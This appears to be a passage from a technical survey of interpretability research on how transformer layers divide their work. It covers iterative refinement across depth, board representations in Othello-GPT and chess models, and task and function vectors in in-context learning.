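If a model still works after losing a layer, many of its layers may only refine a guess. On this view, often called iterative inference, each layer moves the vector slightly closer to the final prediction, and nearby layers do overlapping work. A checklist would then describe the later layers poorly, because they would be adjusting old entries instead of adding new ones.

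*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) gives the strongest evidence for this view, from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Layers in the second half contributed much less to the stream than those in the first, with a clear change between the halves, and skipping them affected later computation much less. The researchers found no evidence that the models used the extra depth to combine intermediate results on questions that require several steps. They also trained linear maps from the activations of a shallow model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers.

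The size of a layer's contribution relative to the stream is only a rough guide to the layer's importance. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream. After 4 layers the stream has length 2, so the next layer's addition is half as long as the stream. After 36 layers the stream has length 6, so an equally large addition is only a sixth as long. The stream's growth can't explain an abrupt change in relative contribution at the midpoint, but it makes a gradual decline weaker evidence that later layers matter less.

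The failure to find intermediate results is also hard to reconcile with the sum in the previous section, where changing 21 or 42 in the second half of a Claude model's layers changed the final answer. This large model therefore builds on intermediate results in those layers, at least for short sums.

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect with a task whose difficulty they could control. They gave models stories that describe a chain of two to ten family relations and stop just before the answer. In one of the shortest, Michael is the father of John, whose sister is Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The answer is always one token, so the model has to work it out in a single pass. The models came from several model families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

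The logit lens showed family words becoming highly likely about two thirds of the way through every model. In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to emerge at the same layer regardless of the chain's length. In some larger ones, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answers to easy stories emerged several layers before answers to hard ones.

Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story, then restored the original activation at a single layer and position to see how far this brought back the original answer. Suppose the model scores the original answer 4 points above the new one in the original story and 2 points below it in the changed story. If restoring one activation puts the original answer 1 point above the new one, it has recovered 3 of the 6 points, or half the difference. By repeating this at every layer, they could follow the information from the relation's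 own position to the end of the text. In longer stories, the information generally left its original position at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the final position earlier, though not in a version with more kinds of relation.

These effects are modest, and the restoration tests used at most 30 stories per setting. The effects became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. Harder answers then emerged later, and the models used more of their layers to combine relations. But the models lost their general ability with language and did poorly on chains longer than those in training. Models with only their attention weights changed kept that ability and could handle longer chains, but their answers emerged at about the same depth however hard the story was. So transformers can learn to build answers step by step over many layers,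 but a general-purpose model may need most of those layers for other work.

The same experiments complicate the idea of a sharpening stage. In most models, the family words lost some probability in the last layers and the prediction became less certain. Phi-4-Reasoning was the extreme case. Its accuracy on ten-step stories reached up to 50% in the intermediate layers but fell to 10% at the end, where its top choice was often a blank line to fill in. This may be partly because it was trained for a different prompt format.

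### Models that reuse their layers

Some recent models run the same block of layers several times by design. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studies four of them: Ouro, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to a looped model. Repeating the block doesn't ruin these models' activations or output, because they were trained to run that way.

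In every model except Ouro, each layer's output soon became nearly the same from one loop to the next. Different layers settled on different vectors, so the model repeated a fixed cycle. Attention patterns also repeated, and the stages of an ordinary model generally recurred within every loop. In the converted Llama, separate layers before and after the loop handled the opening and closing stages, while the loop repeated the middle ones. Huginn also settled into a cycle, but its attention didn't follow the stages of any known ordinary model, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to its repeated rescaling of the stream.

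This makes it hard to treat a layer's depth as a measure of how abstract its representations are. A layer in the fifth loop has the same weights as in the first and does much the same job, though it comes dozens of steps later. Once the cycle has settled, each loop returns the vector to its value at the start of that loop, so further loops can't be adding features to a checklist.

### How training could produce two halves

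*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) offers an explanation based on an artificial language with known rules. A symbol at the top expands into two or three symbols, each of these expands again, and after three rounds the result is a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. Each level has eight possible symbols. A small transformer learns to predict the last token from all the earlier ones, without being shown the higher levels.

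In a simplified version of the language, where every symbol expands into exactly three symbols, Parley found the pattern that the ascent claim describes. In a model with three layers, one for each level of rules, a probe on the first layer could predict the last token as well as one level of rules allows. A probe on the second layer could do as well as two levels allow, and a probe on the third as well as all three allow.

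When a symbol can expand into either two or three symbols, the structure becomes ambiguous. The last three tokens might form one unit, or only the last two might, with the third from the end belonging to something else. A model that uses only the local rules has to choose between about 2 candidates in the simplified language and the equivalent of about 3.4 in the ambiguous one. Narrowing them down requires the rest of the sentence.

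The standard solution is the inside-outside algorithm, which works upward from the tokens to find the larger units they could form, then back down, using the whole sentence to rule out units that don't fit. Transformers with 6 and 12 layers developed a similar organization. The highest-level symbol that Parley probed for became readable around the middle layer, and the prediction of the last token improved step by step through the second half of the layers.

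Learning followed the same order. Early in training, the models used only the last few tokens and the first few layers. They then learned to represent higher and higher symbols, and the error dropped with each new one. Models needed more than three layers to master the ambiguous language; six were enough, and doubling them to twelve barely changed the course of learning. The turning point came at the middle layer in both the six-layer and twelve-layer models, which resembles the match by relative depth that Csordás and colleagues found in real models.

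The evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the second half uses the symbols the first half makes readable. Real language also has no fixed number of levels. But the comparison gives a reason why "refining a guess" can be useful, because in an ambiguous sentence, going from the structure back to a particular word is half of the work.

### What the damage measures

Deleting a layer removes its contribution and also gives the later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. Either change could cause the resulting failure. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the first layer's MLP produces the marker's giant vector, so deleting that layer would also stop the heads in later layers from switching off. In models that work the same way, this could cause some of the severe damage that Lad and colleagues attribute to missing word information. Restoring an activation from a similar story,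 as Curth and colleagues did, is a gentler test because the new vector comes from real text.

Small effects can also be misleading, since other layers may compensate for a missing one. Averages over ordinary text also include many easy tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, that a damaged model can still predict. Sun and colleagues cite work by Kim and co-authors in which models with deleted layers remained worse at factual questions and long answers even after retraining.

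Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, removed selected attention heads and found that the middle layers were important. They scored each head by how much its activity combined with that of other heads rather than duplicating it. High-scoring heads were most common in the middle layers. In Gemma 3 12B, removing high-scoring heads reduced reasoning accuracy much more than removing heads at random, and removing low-scoring heads did the least harm. The score uses only the strength of each head's output over time, so it can't show what the heads combine.

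### Ascent as far as the middle

Reversing the layers is the most direct test of whether each one builds on the one before. Suppose that each of ten middle layers could add its feature only if the previous layer had already added its own. In reverse order, nine of them would lack the feature they needed, and the result would be hardly better than skipping all ten. Sun and colleagues found that reversal did less damage than skipping, so most middle layers can do something useful without their usual predecessor. The steeper losses in mathematics suggest that some tasks do depend on a chain of steps, although the length of the answers may account for part of the difference.

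The layers still follow a loose order, but their representations don't become steadily more abstract all the way to the output. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3 sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. Probes trained to recognise the pattern in one set of words transferred best to the other set in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to recover. After that, the model has to turn its general representation into a particular token, which may be only a fragment of a word, such as the "edly" in "crookedly".

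## Board positions inside models trained on game moves

Researchers looking for features in a model of ordinary text have to guess what its checklist might contain, and a failed probe may only mean they guessed wrong. Board games remove much of this doubt. A model trained only on lists of moves is never given the board, but researchers can replay the moves to see what was on every square at any point in the game. The position also determines which moves are legal, so they can calculate how the model's predictions should change if its internal board were different.

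### Othello without a board

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on a board of 8 by 8 squares, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Two discs of each colour start in the centre, and Black moves first. On each move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in an unbroken straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the discs in between to their own colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

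A disc can flip many times, but a move list gives only the squares in the order players filled them. To find out who owns a disc now, you have to work out which moves flipped it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 human championship games. The first copy's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check for memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

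Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained model. A probe with a hidden layer of its own got only 1.7% wrong after the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained model, so its accuracy depended on what the model had learned. They concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly. This looked like a clear counterexample to the idea that features are directions, since the features were few, definite and obviously useful.

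### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model, Othello-GPT, using different labels. Because the model predicts moves for both players in turn, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes classified 91–99.6% of squares correctly, depending on the layer, compared with 62–75% when the labels were black and white.

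The first two moves of a game show how different the labellings are. White starts with a disc on D5 and Black with one on D4. Black plays C5, which flips the disc on D5 to black, and White replies with C6, which flips that disc back to white.

| Position | To move | D5: colour | D5: owner | D4: colour | D4: owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | yours | black | mine |
| After Black plays C5 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
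| After White plays C6 | Black | white | yours | black | mine |

The disc on D5 is labelled "yours" throughout, even though it changes colour twice. The disc on D4 never changes colour, so its label switches between "mine" and "yours" with every move.

A little algebra explains why the linear probes for colour failed. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let *t* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if *m* × *t* = 1 and white if *m* × *t* = −1. Suppose the activations store *m* and *t* along two directions. A linear probe for colour then computes *am* + *bt* + *k*, where *a*, *b* and *k* are numbers it learns, and the possible scores are

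black disc: *a* + *b* + *k* (Black to move) or −*a* − *b* + *k* (White to move)

white disc: −*a* + *b* + *k* (Black to move) or *a* − *b* + *k* (White to move)

The two scores for a black disc average *k*, and so do the two for a white disc. No weights can therefore put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. A probe with two ReLU neurons can do it easily, because

ReLU(*m* + *t* − 1) + ReLU(−*m* − *t* − 1)

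equals 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The flexible probes may have been doing this multiplication themselves, on top of an entry that the model stores linearly.

So whether the independence claim holds for the same activations depends on the checklist's wording. To read "black", an observer has to know whose turn it is, while reading "mine" requires no other entry. Nanda and colleagues give an example of the same problem from physics. If a model of gravity has a neuron that tracks the square of the distance between two objects, it is unclear whether the neuron represents distance non-linearly or squared distance linearly.

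This flexibility could also make the linear hypothesis impossible to refute, because someone can always look for new labels after a probe fails. In this case, the model's attention heads provide independent support for the new labels. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's, so they switch between odd and even positions every turn. In his blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda also describes the original finding as a puzzle for the linear view, which makes the relabelling more like a successful prediction than an after-the-fact defence.

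High accuracy can also mislead, because much of the board is easy to guess. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) gave a classifier a summary of the moves that included who had played on each square and how long ago, but no information about flips. The classifier got 80% of squares right, or 64% counting only occupied squares. A linear black/white probe on the model's activations got 74%, below the classifier's 80%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, the classifier got 81% and the linear probe 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the classifier and a perfect score.

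### Changing one disc

To test whether the model uses its internal board, Li and colleagues changed one square on that board without changing the move list. They repeatedly made small changes to the activations, each calculated to push their probe's output towards the new disc, until the output matched it. They edited only the activations at the latest move, but did so in every layer from about the middle of the model to the end. An edit to a single layer can fail because later layers still have access to the old board. In one example, the probe's output returned to the original disc one layer after the edit, and the new disc remained only after further edits.

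If the altered board allows ten moves, a correct model should rank those ten highest. Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for the illegal move on the list and one for the legal move it displaced. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors after the edits, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered boards. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where memorizing similar games would have helped little. The average there was 0.06 errors, down from 2.59.

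Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with much simpler arithmetic:

new activation = old activation + α × direction for "mine"

where α sets the strength. They added the vector at each layer, and the model averaged 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc from the model's board and gave 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

These experiments give better evidence than most studies of ordinary language can that the model uses these entries. Each edit changes the entry for one square and leaves the others alone, and the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should then become more or less likely. The experiments also support the claim that the entries are independent, at least for single squares, since the edits worked even when they produced an impossible combination of discs.

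Li and colleagues used the same edits to find which squares affect a given prediction. In the copy trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the copy trained on championship games, many other squares also affected the prediction, presumably because strong players choose moves for reasons that involve the whole board.

### From moves to a board

The entry for "empty" is the easiest to compute, because a square that a player has filled never becomes empty again. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares have been played to the current position. Nanda and colleagues calculated what these heads write for each move and found that it points almost opposite to the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 would be exactly opposite). A probe could tell empty from filled squares 76.8%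 of the time before the first layer's attention and 98.9% of the time straight after it, before the first MLP.

Ownership is harder to compute. Replaying the game one move at a time would take a transformer about as many layers as the game has moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves. Attention can instead read from all the earlier moves at once. The model also has a direction for each square that represents whether the latest move flipped the disc there. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted this direction for one flipped disc, the model's predictions mostly fitted a board on which that disc had not been flipped (an average of 0.486 errors, down from 1.686). A disc belongs to whoever placed or flipped it last, so if the vector at each earlier move contains the flips from that move, attention at later positions could retrieve the owner without a replay. Nobody has yet traced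 this whole process through the model.

Some of the steps are visible in single MLP neurons. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted each neuron with a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron fires from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square followed along a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then one's own.

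Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one such pattern and compared positions where that pattern made a particular square legal with positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4 block, the probability of the move fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but the move usually stayed fairly likely without them. Replacing the rule-like neurons with their decision trees hardly affected the model's accuracy, but removing the neurons reduced it sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

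Together these results suggest that layers 0 to 4 mainly build the board and layers 5 and 6 use it to find legal moves. The ascent claim predicts this order, because the entry "F5 is legal" depends on entries for the discs around F5. However, a model doesn't strictly need many layers to build a board. Singh and colleagues cite work by Hazineh and co-authors, who found a linear board even in a model with one layer and one attention head, although it was stronger in deeper models.

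### Simple rules early, complicated ones late

Zhiyuan Zhang's master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), shows how the content of a model's representations changes with depth. Zhang trained a six-layer model on random games of Othello played on a smaller 6×6 board. Again, a linear probe did much better with "mine" and "yours" (98.0%) than with colours (75.5%). Zhang then replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few features are active at a time, and tried to predict each feature from about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game.

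The F1 score measures how well a rule describes a feature. It is high only if the rule predicts most of the moments when the feature is active and rarely predicts activity when it is not. Simple rules described 58.1% of the features in the first layer almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.99, but only 1.8% of those in the last layer. One first-layer feature was active until somebody played on either of two squares. A second-layer feature marked the end of the game by being active when there were at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves. One of the few simple features in the fifth layer was active when the opponent held a certain square.

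Many of the clearest first-layer features therefore describe the move list rather than the board. The steep decline also depends on the strict threshold. With an F1 threshold of 0.90, the share falls from 85% in the first layer to 49% in the fourth, then rises to 71% in the last. Zhang points out that the trees in the last layer are often too deep for a person to understand, so a rule with a good score isn't necessarily a readable entry. Zhang wrote the list of facts by hand, and 13–20% of the features appeared to need facts that were not on it.

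Zhang kept the original model's accuracy almost unchanged, which makes it less likely that poor transcoders caused the decline. The last layer also had more features active at a time, about 228 compared with 14 in the first. A few clean yes-or-no entries may not be useful in a layer that has to score every possible move.

### When the moves come before the board

If Othello-GPT always worked out the board first and then the legal moves, probes should be able to read the complete board at an earlier layer than the one where the model has the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this at every point in their test games. In the first half of a game, the board usually did come first. From about move 30 onward, the model increasingly often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the complete board, and sometimes they couldn't read the complete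 board at any layer.

They suggest that the model has a shortcut for late positions. Most of the few empty squares left are legal moves, so "empty and surrounded by discs" may be a good enough rule. Relaxing the test to require only the squares that make the moves legal did not remove the effect. But the model still used its board representation late in the game, since edits to discs after move 30 still worked, averaging 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit. The model may combine both methods, or make a quick prediction in early layers and correct it with the board later. Either way, it does not always finish the earlier entries on the checklist before computing a later one.

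### A board model or a bag of heuristics

Othello has a single rule for flipping discs, which applies everywhere on the board and in every direction, so a compact program would contain it only once. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues argued that the model instead uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron in layer 1 pushes the entries for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This can be wrong, because A4 may have been legal because of a different line, and those discs may not have flipped. Other rules then have to correct the mistake, and the researchers did find that the model often strengthens and weakens its board entries from layer to layer. They could not rule out that it also contains one compact algorithm.

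This is evidence about how the model computes the board, and it doesn't undermine the results of the editing experiments. A person might also keep an accurate chart by following dozens of clumsy rules. The checklist picture requires only that later layers use the entries, however clumsily earlier layers fill them in. The difference matters in unusual games, where a collection of local rules may fail when one general rule would not.

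One commenter on the post doubted that the general rule was a realistic alternative. A transformer can't loop back and reuse the same weights within a single prediction, so it needs a separate copy of a rule for each place or layer where it applies the rule. The commenter thought a bag of heuristics might be close to the best possible solution for this architecture.

Keyon Vafa and co-authors raised a more serious problem with the copy trained on championship games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a model that relies on the board should then make the same predictions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) summarise the results in *From States to Dynamics*. The championship copy would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games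 it produced became invalid. The copy trained on random games did not have this weakness.

Vafa and different co-authors later studied inductive bias, which is what a model tends to assume when it learns a new task from a few examples. They found that models trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This fits the training, which rewards correct moves rather than correct boards. It also means that even if a probe can read the board from a model, the model may not rely on that board when the task changes.

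In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the board model by testing a wider range of models. They trained GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 on Othello games. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text did not help, and it often made the results worse when there was less game data. They also found that a linear map could bring one model's internal vectors close to another's, with average cosine similarities between 69% and 97%, and they took this as strong evidence that the models learn the same board.

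The comparison between models is weaker than the scores suggest. It used models that had learned from only 20,000 games and still got 24–38% of their next moves wrong in the random games. Models that often break the rules can hardly all have an accurate board, so the similarity must come partly from something else, such as which moves tend to occur close together. The method also compares the models with each other and never with the actual position. The low error rates show that the original result was not a quirk of GPT-2, but they are compatible with either side of the dispute. (Zhang, oddly, cites the study as evidence for local heuristics.)

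Cao and colleagues looked for signs of the rules themselves. Their linear probes on the random-game copy could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could tell whether an illegal move broke the rule about empty squares, trapping discs or turns. The researchers also tried a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and looks for a change in the usual pattern. Given one illegal and one legal move, it scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers did not test whether the model uses any of this information.

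The copy trained on random games has real board entries and uses them, even though many separate local rules fill them in. The copy trained on championship games represents the board less accurately and less consistently. Even the best of Li and colleagues' flexible probes got 9.4% of the squares wrong on this copy. The championship copy also learned from far fewer games, so it is unclear whether the human style of play or the shortage of data caused this.

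### Chess

Researchers can use chess to test whether these results depend on random games with simple rules. Li and colleagues took the idea for their experiment from Toshniwal and co-authors, who had trained language models on chess moves. Those models predicted legal moves well enough to suggest that they tracked the pieces, but Toshniwal and co-authors did not examine the models' internal representations.

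In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained a transformer to predict the next character in written records of real chess games. Linear probes could read the board from the model's activations, and editing the board represented there changed its moves accordingly. The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict moves because weak and strong players choose different ones. Adding a direction for skill to the activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. A model trained on human games can therefore have a usable linear board, so the weakness of the championship Othello model need not apply to all such models. Skill is also a different kind of entry on the feature checklist from a chess piece, since it varies by degree and has no location on the board.

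Chess networks that are not language models provide further evidence. They receive the current position as input, so finding the board inside them would be no surprise, but they also seem to represent future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each square much as a language model treats a token. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe predicted the network's best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Changing the activations on the squares of those future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's current move, which suggests that the network uses them when choosing it. The feature checklist can therefore include moves that haven't been played yet.

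*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a similar network into features and interprets each one by looking at the squares where it is most active. Three human players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, and the transcoder features averaged 4.15 out of 5. They averaged 2.25 for complexity, so the features that people can recognise are mostly fairly simple.

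Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a chess transformer on positions unlike those in its training data, including games of Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in a random order. The network still consistently chose legal moves, which memorized openings could not explain. Its strategy adapted less well, and it was weaker than programs that search through possible continuations. Knowledge of how the pieces move seems to transfer to new positions more easily than knowledge of which moves are good.

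### From games to ordinary text

Othello-GPT's training strongly favored learning the board. The board has only 64 squares with three possible states each, it determines all the legal moves, and the 20 million random training games cover almost every local pattern. A text about a dinner party has no such complete description, and a language model can predict most of its words without representing where each guest is sitting. The game results show that next-token training can produce a list of linear entries that the model then uses, but not how much of a language model's computation works this way.

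A language model has to handle many different "games" at once, and it could either keep separate entries for each or share them. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained small models on mixtures of Othello variants that share the same moves but have different rules. The models used largely the same board entries for all the variants, and probe directions found for one variant could edit the board in another nearly as well as directions found for that other variant. When two variants differed only in which token stood for which square, a single rotation turned one representation into the other. The entries seem to belong to the structure of the game and not to particular tokens. A language model would need entries of this kind to use the same one for "question" in Spanish and in English.

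The problem with the disc labels applies more directly to language models. Labelling discs "black" and "white" is natural for a person, but it made a linear representation look non-linear until Nanda and colleagues tried other labels. Most probes for language use categories that linguists or psychologists invented for other purposes, and researchers have no equivalent of a move list for checking whether the model uses the same categories.

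Garg's comparison with simple guesses also works for ordinary text, and it makes some well-known results look less impressive. Predicting where places lie on a world map from the spelling of their names alone gives an *R*² (the share of the variation a prediction explains) of 0.61. The published probes on Llama 2 reach 0.88 to 0.91, so the model clearly adds something. For places within New York City, spelling gives 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 and 0.36, which is little or no improvement. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status score 94–98%, but a classifier that sees only the words of the conversation gets 92–98%. Language models playing users with those attributes generated the conversations, so the text often reveals the attributes, and the high scores don't settle whether the model has an entry for the user.

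## How models represent the task they are asked to do

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model usually continues with "slow", although the prompt doesn't mention opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from examples in its context while its weights stay the same. If the checklist picture is right, some layer computes an entry such as "task: opposites" from the examples, and later layers use it to choose a word.

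Researchers test for that entry by copying a vector from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them and checking whether the model now does the task. This is a stronger test than looking for the entry with a probe.

### How to transplant a task

The simplest version starts with many prompts that show different pairs of opposites and all end in an arrow. The researcher runs the model on each one, saves the vector at the final arrow after some layer, and takes the average:

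*v* = average of *h*(final arrow), over prompts with examples of the task

The words differ from prompt to prompt, so their traces mostly average out, and what the prompts have in common remains. The researcher then runs the model on "fast →" alone and adds the average at the arrow, after the same layer:

new *h* = *h* + *v*

The remaining layers run as usual. If the model now answers "slow", and gives the right opposites for other words too, then *v* contains enough information about the task for those layers to carry it out. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this at layer 12 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. The model gave the correct opposite 24.3% of the time.

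Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently got better results with a slightly different procedure in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Because the vector at the arrow might already contain the answer to the prompt's own question, they ended the example prompt with an irrelevant word, such as "plum", and saved the vector at the arrow after it, which they called a task vector. They then ran the model on only the real question, "fast", and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's vector with the task vector instead of adding to it. Later layers could still read "fast" from its own position, but they could get information about the examples only from the task vector.

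Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They chose the layer that worked best on separate questions, which was always an intermediate one. The transplant kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in view. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B:

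| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Country to capital city | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Opposites | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| First item of a list | 77% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is weak evidence because the model mostly picks the first item without any help. The past-tense result is much stronger evidence, since the model almost never produces the past tense unprompted. Results also varied between models. On English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B scored 26% with the vector and 76% with the examples.

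In another test, the examples stayed in the prompt but the inserted vector came from a different task. With examples of "next letter" and a vector for "upper case", LLaMA 7B put the letter in upper case 77% of the time. With examples of the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples, but the output mostly matched the vector's task.

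### Ten attention heads

Todd and colleagues suspected that the average vector contained a lot of irrelevant material, so they looked for the components that supply the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples ("hot → small, big → cold") so that the examples no longer followed a rule. Then they replaced the output of one attention head with its average output on proper examples of the task, and measured

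effect of the head = P(right answer) after the replacement − P(right answer) before it

If a head's output raises the probability of "slow" from 0.10 to 0.18, the head's effect is 0.08. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* averages these effects over many tasks and keeps the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest averages. Most of these heads are in the early-middle layers, and they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

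A function vector contains only the outputs of a few attention heads from several layers, whereas a task vector contains the full hidden state at one token position after one layer. Todd and colleagues added their vectors about a third of the way through each model's layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

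| Model and layer | No examples | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, layer 9 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, layer 15 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, layer 26 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues added the plain average of the activations to the vector at a fixed layer of GPT-J and reached only 9.5% without examples. Hendel and colleagues got high scores on the same model, but they chose the best layer and replaced the vector instead of adding to it.

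The function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given text of the form "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J supplied the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it. With the English-to-French vector, it sometimes translated a whole sentence, although the examples contained only single words.

Both studies used the logit lens to decode their vectors into vocabulary tokens. In GPT-J, the top tokens for the capital-city task were cities such as Moscow and Bangkok, and those for opposites included "negate" and "counterpart", but those for English-to-French translation were nonsense. Hendel and colleagues found "English" and "translate" among the top tokens for French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B. In Pythia 12B, they found mostly single letters and words like "in" and "and".

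Todd and colleagues then built new vectors that gave the same top 100 tokens as the originals, in the same proportions. Replacing the originals with these vectors cut accuracy from 48.2% to 4.8% on opposites and from 83.2% to 58.1% on capital cities. Most of what makes a function vector work therefore does not show up in its top tokens, as *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) also argues. Later layers can use a "task" entry even if a lens cannot display a name for it.

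### One blended example

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes counting a task vector as formed only if inserting it works better than giving the model no examples and nearly as well as giving it examples. The "previous letter" vector in LLaMA 13B is a doubtful case by that standard, because inserting it gives 34% accuracy, compared with 50% when the model is given examples.

According to Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, the vector is a weighted blend of the examples, and it works by standing in for a single example. They derived this from a simplified transformer whose attention has no softmax. Learning from examples then amounts to estimating a matrix *W* that turns inputs into outputs. If the blended example has input *a* and output *b*, the estimate is proportional to *b a*ᵀ, so a new input *x* gives

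*Wx* = (*a* · *x*) *b*

Every result is a multiple of *b*. In a two-way task such as "a → A, B → b", the model has to change lower case to upper and upper case to lower, so *W* would have to turn *x* into *y* and *y* back into *x*. Both *x* and *y* would then be multiples of *b*, which is possible only if *y* = *x* or *y* = −*x*. A single vector should therefore fail on most two-way tasks, except copying and perhaps opposites.

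Results on Llama 7B were mostly similar. With the task vector, the model scored 91% at changing letters to upper case and 99% at changing them to lower case. When the prompt mixed the two, it scored only 55% with the task vector, compared with 100% with the examples themselves. The letter was usually right, but the case was close to random. On mixed singulars and plurals, the model scored 51% with the task vector and 76% with the examples. The task vector worked well for copying (98%) and fairly well for opposites (73%, compared with 83% for the examples).

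Taken literally, though, the formula would also prevent a single vector from giving "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, since the two answers aren't multiples of one vector. Real models can do this because their later layers already contain the facts, and the vector only has to indicate which kind of fact to supply. A simpler explanation for the failures may be that a blend of "make it upper case" and "make it lower case" doesn't specify which to do. The checklist could describe this task with the entry "swap the case", but the transplanted vector evidently doesn't work like such an entry.

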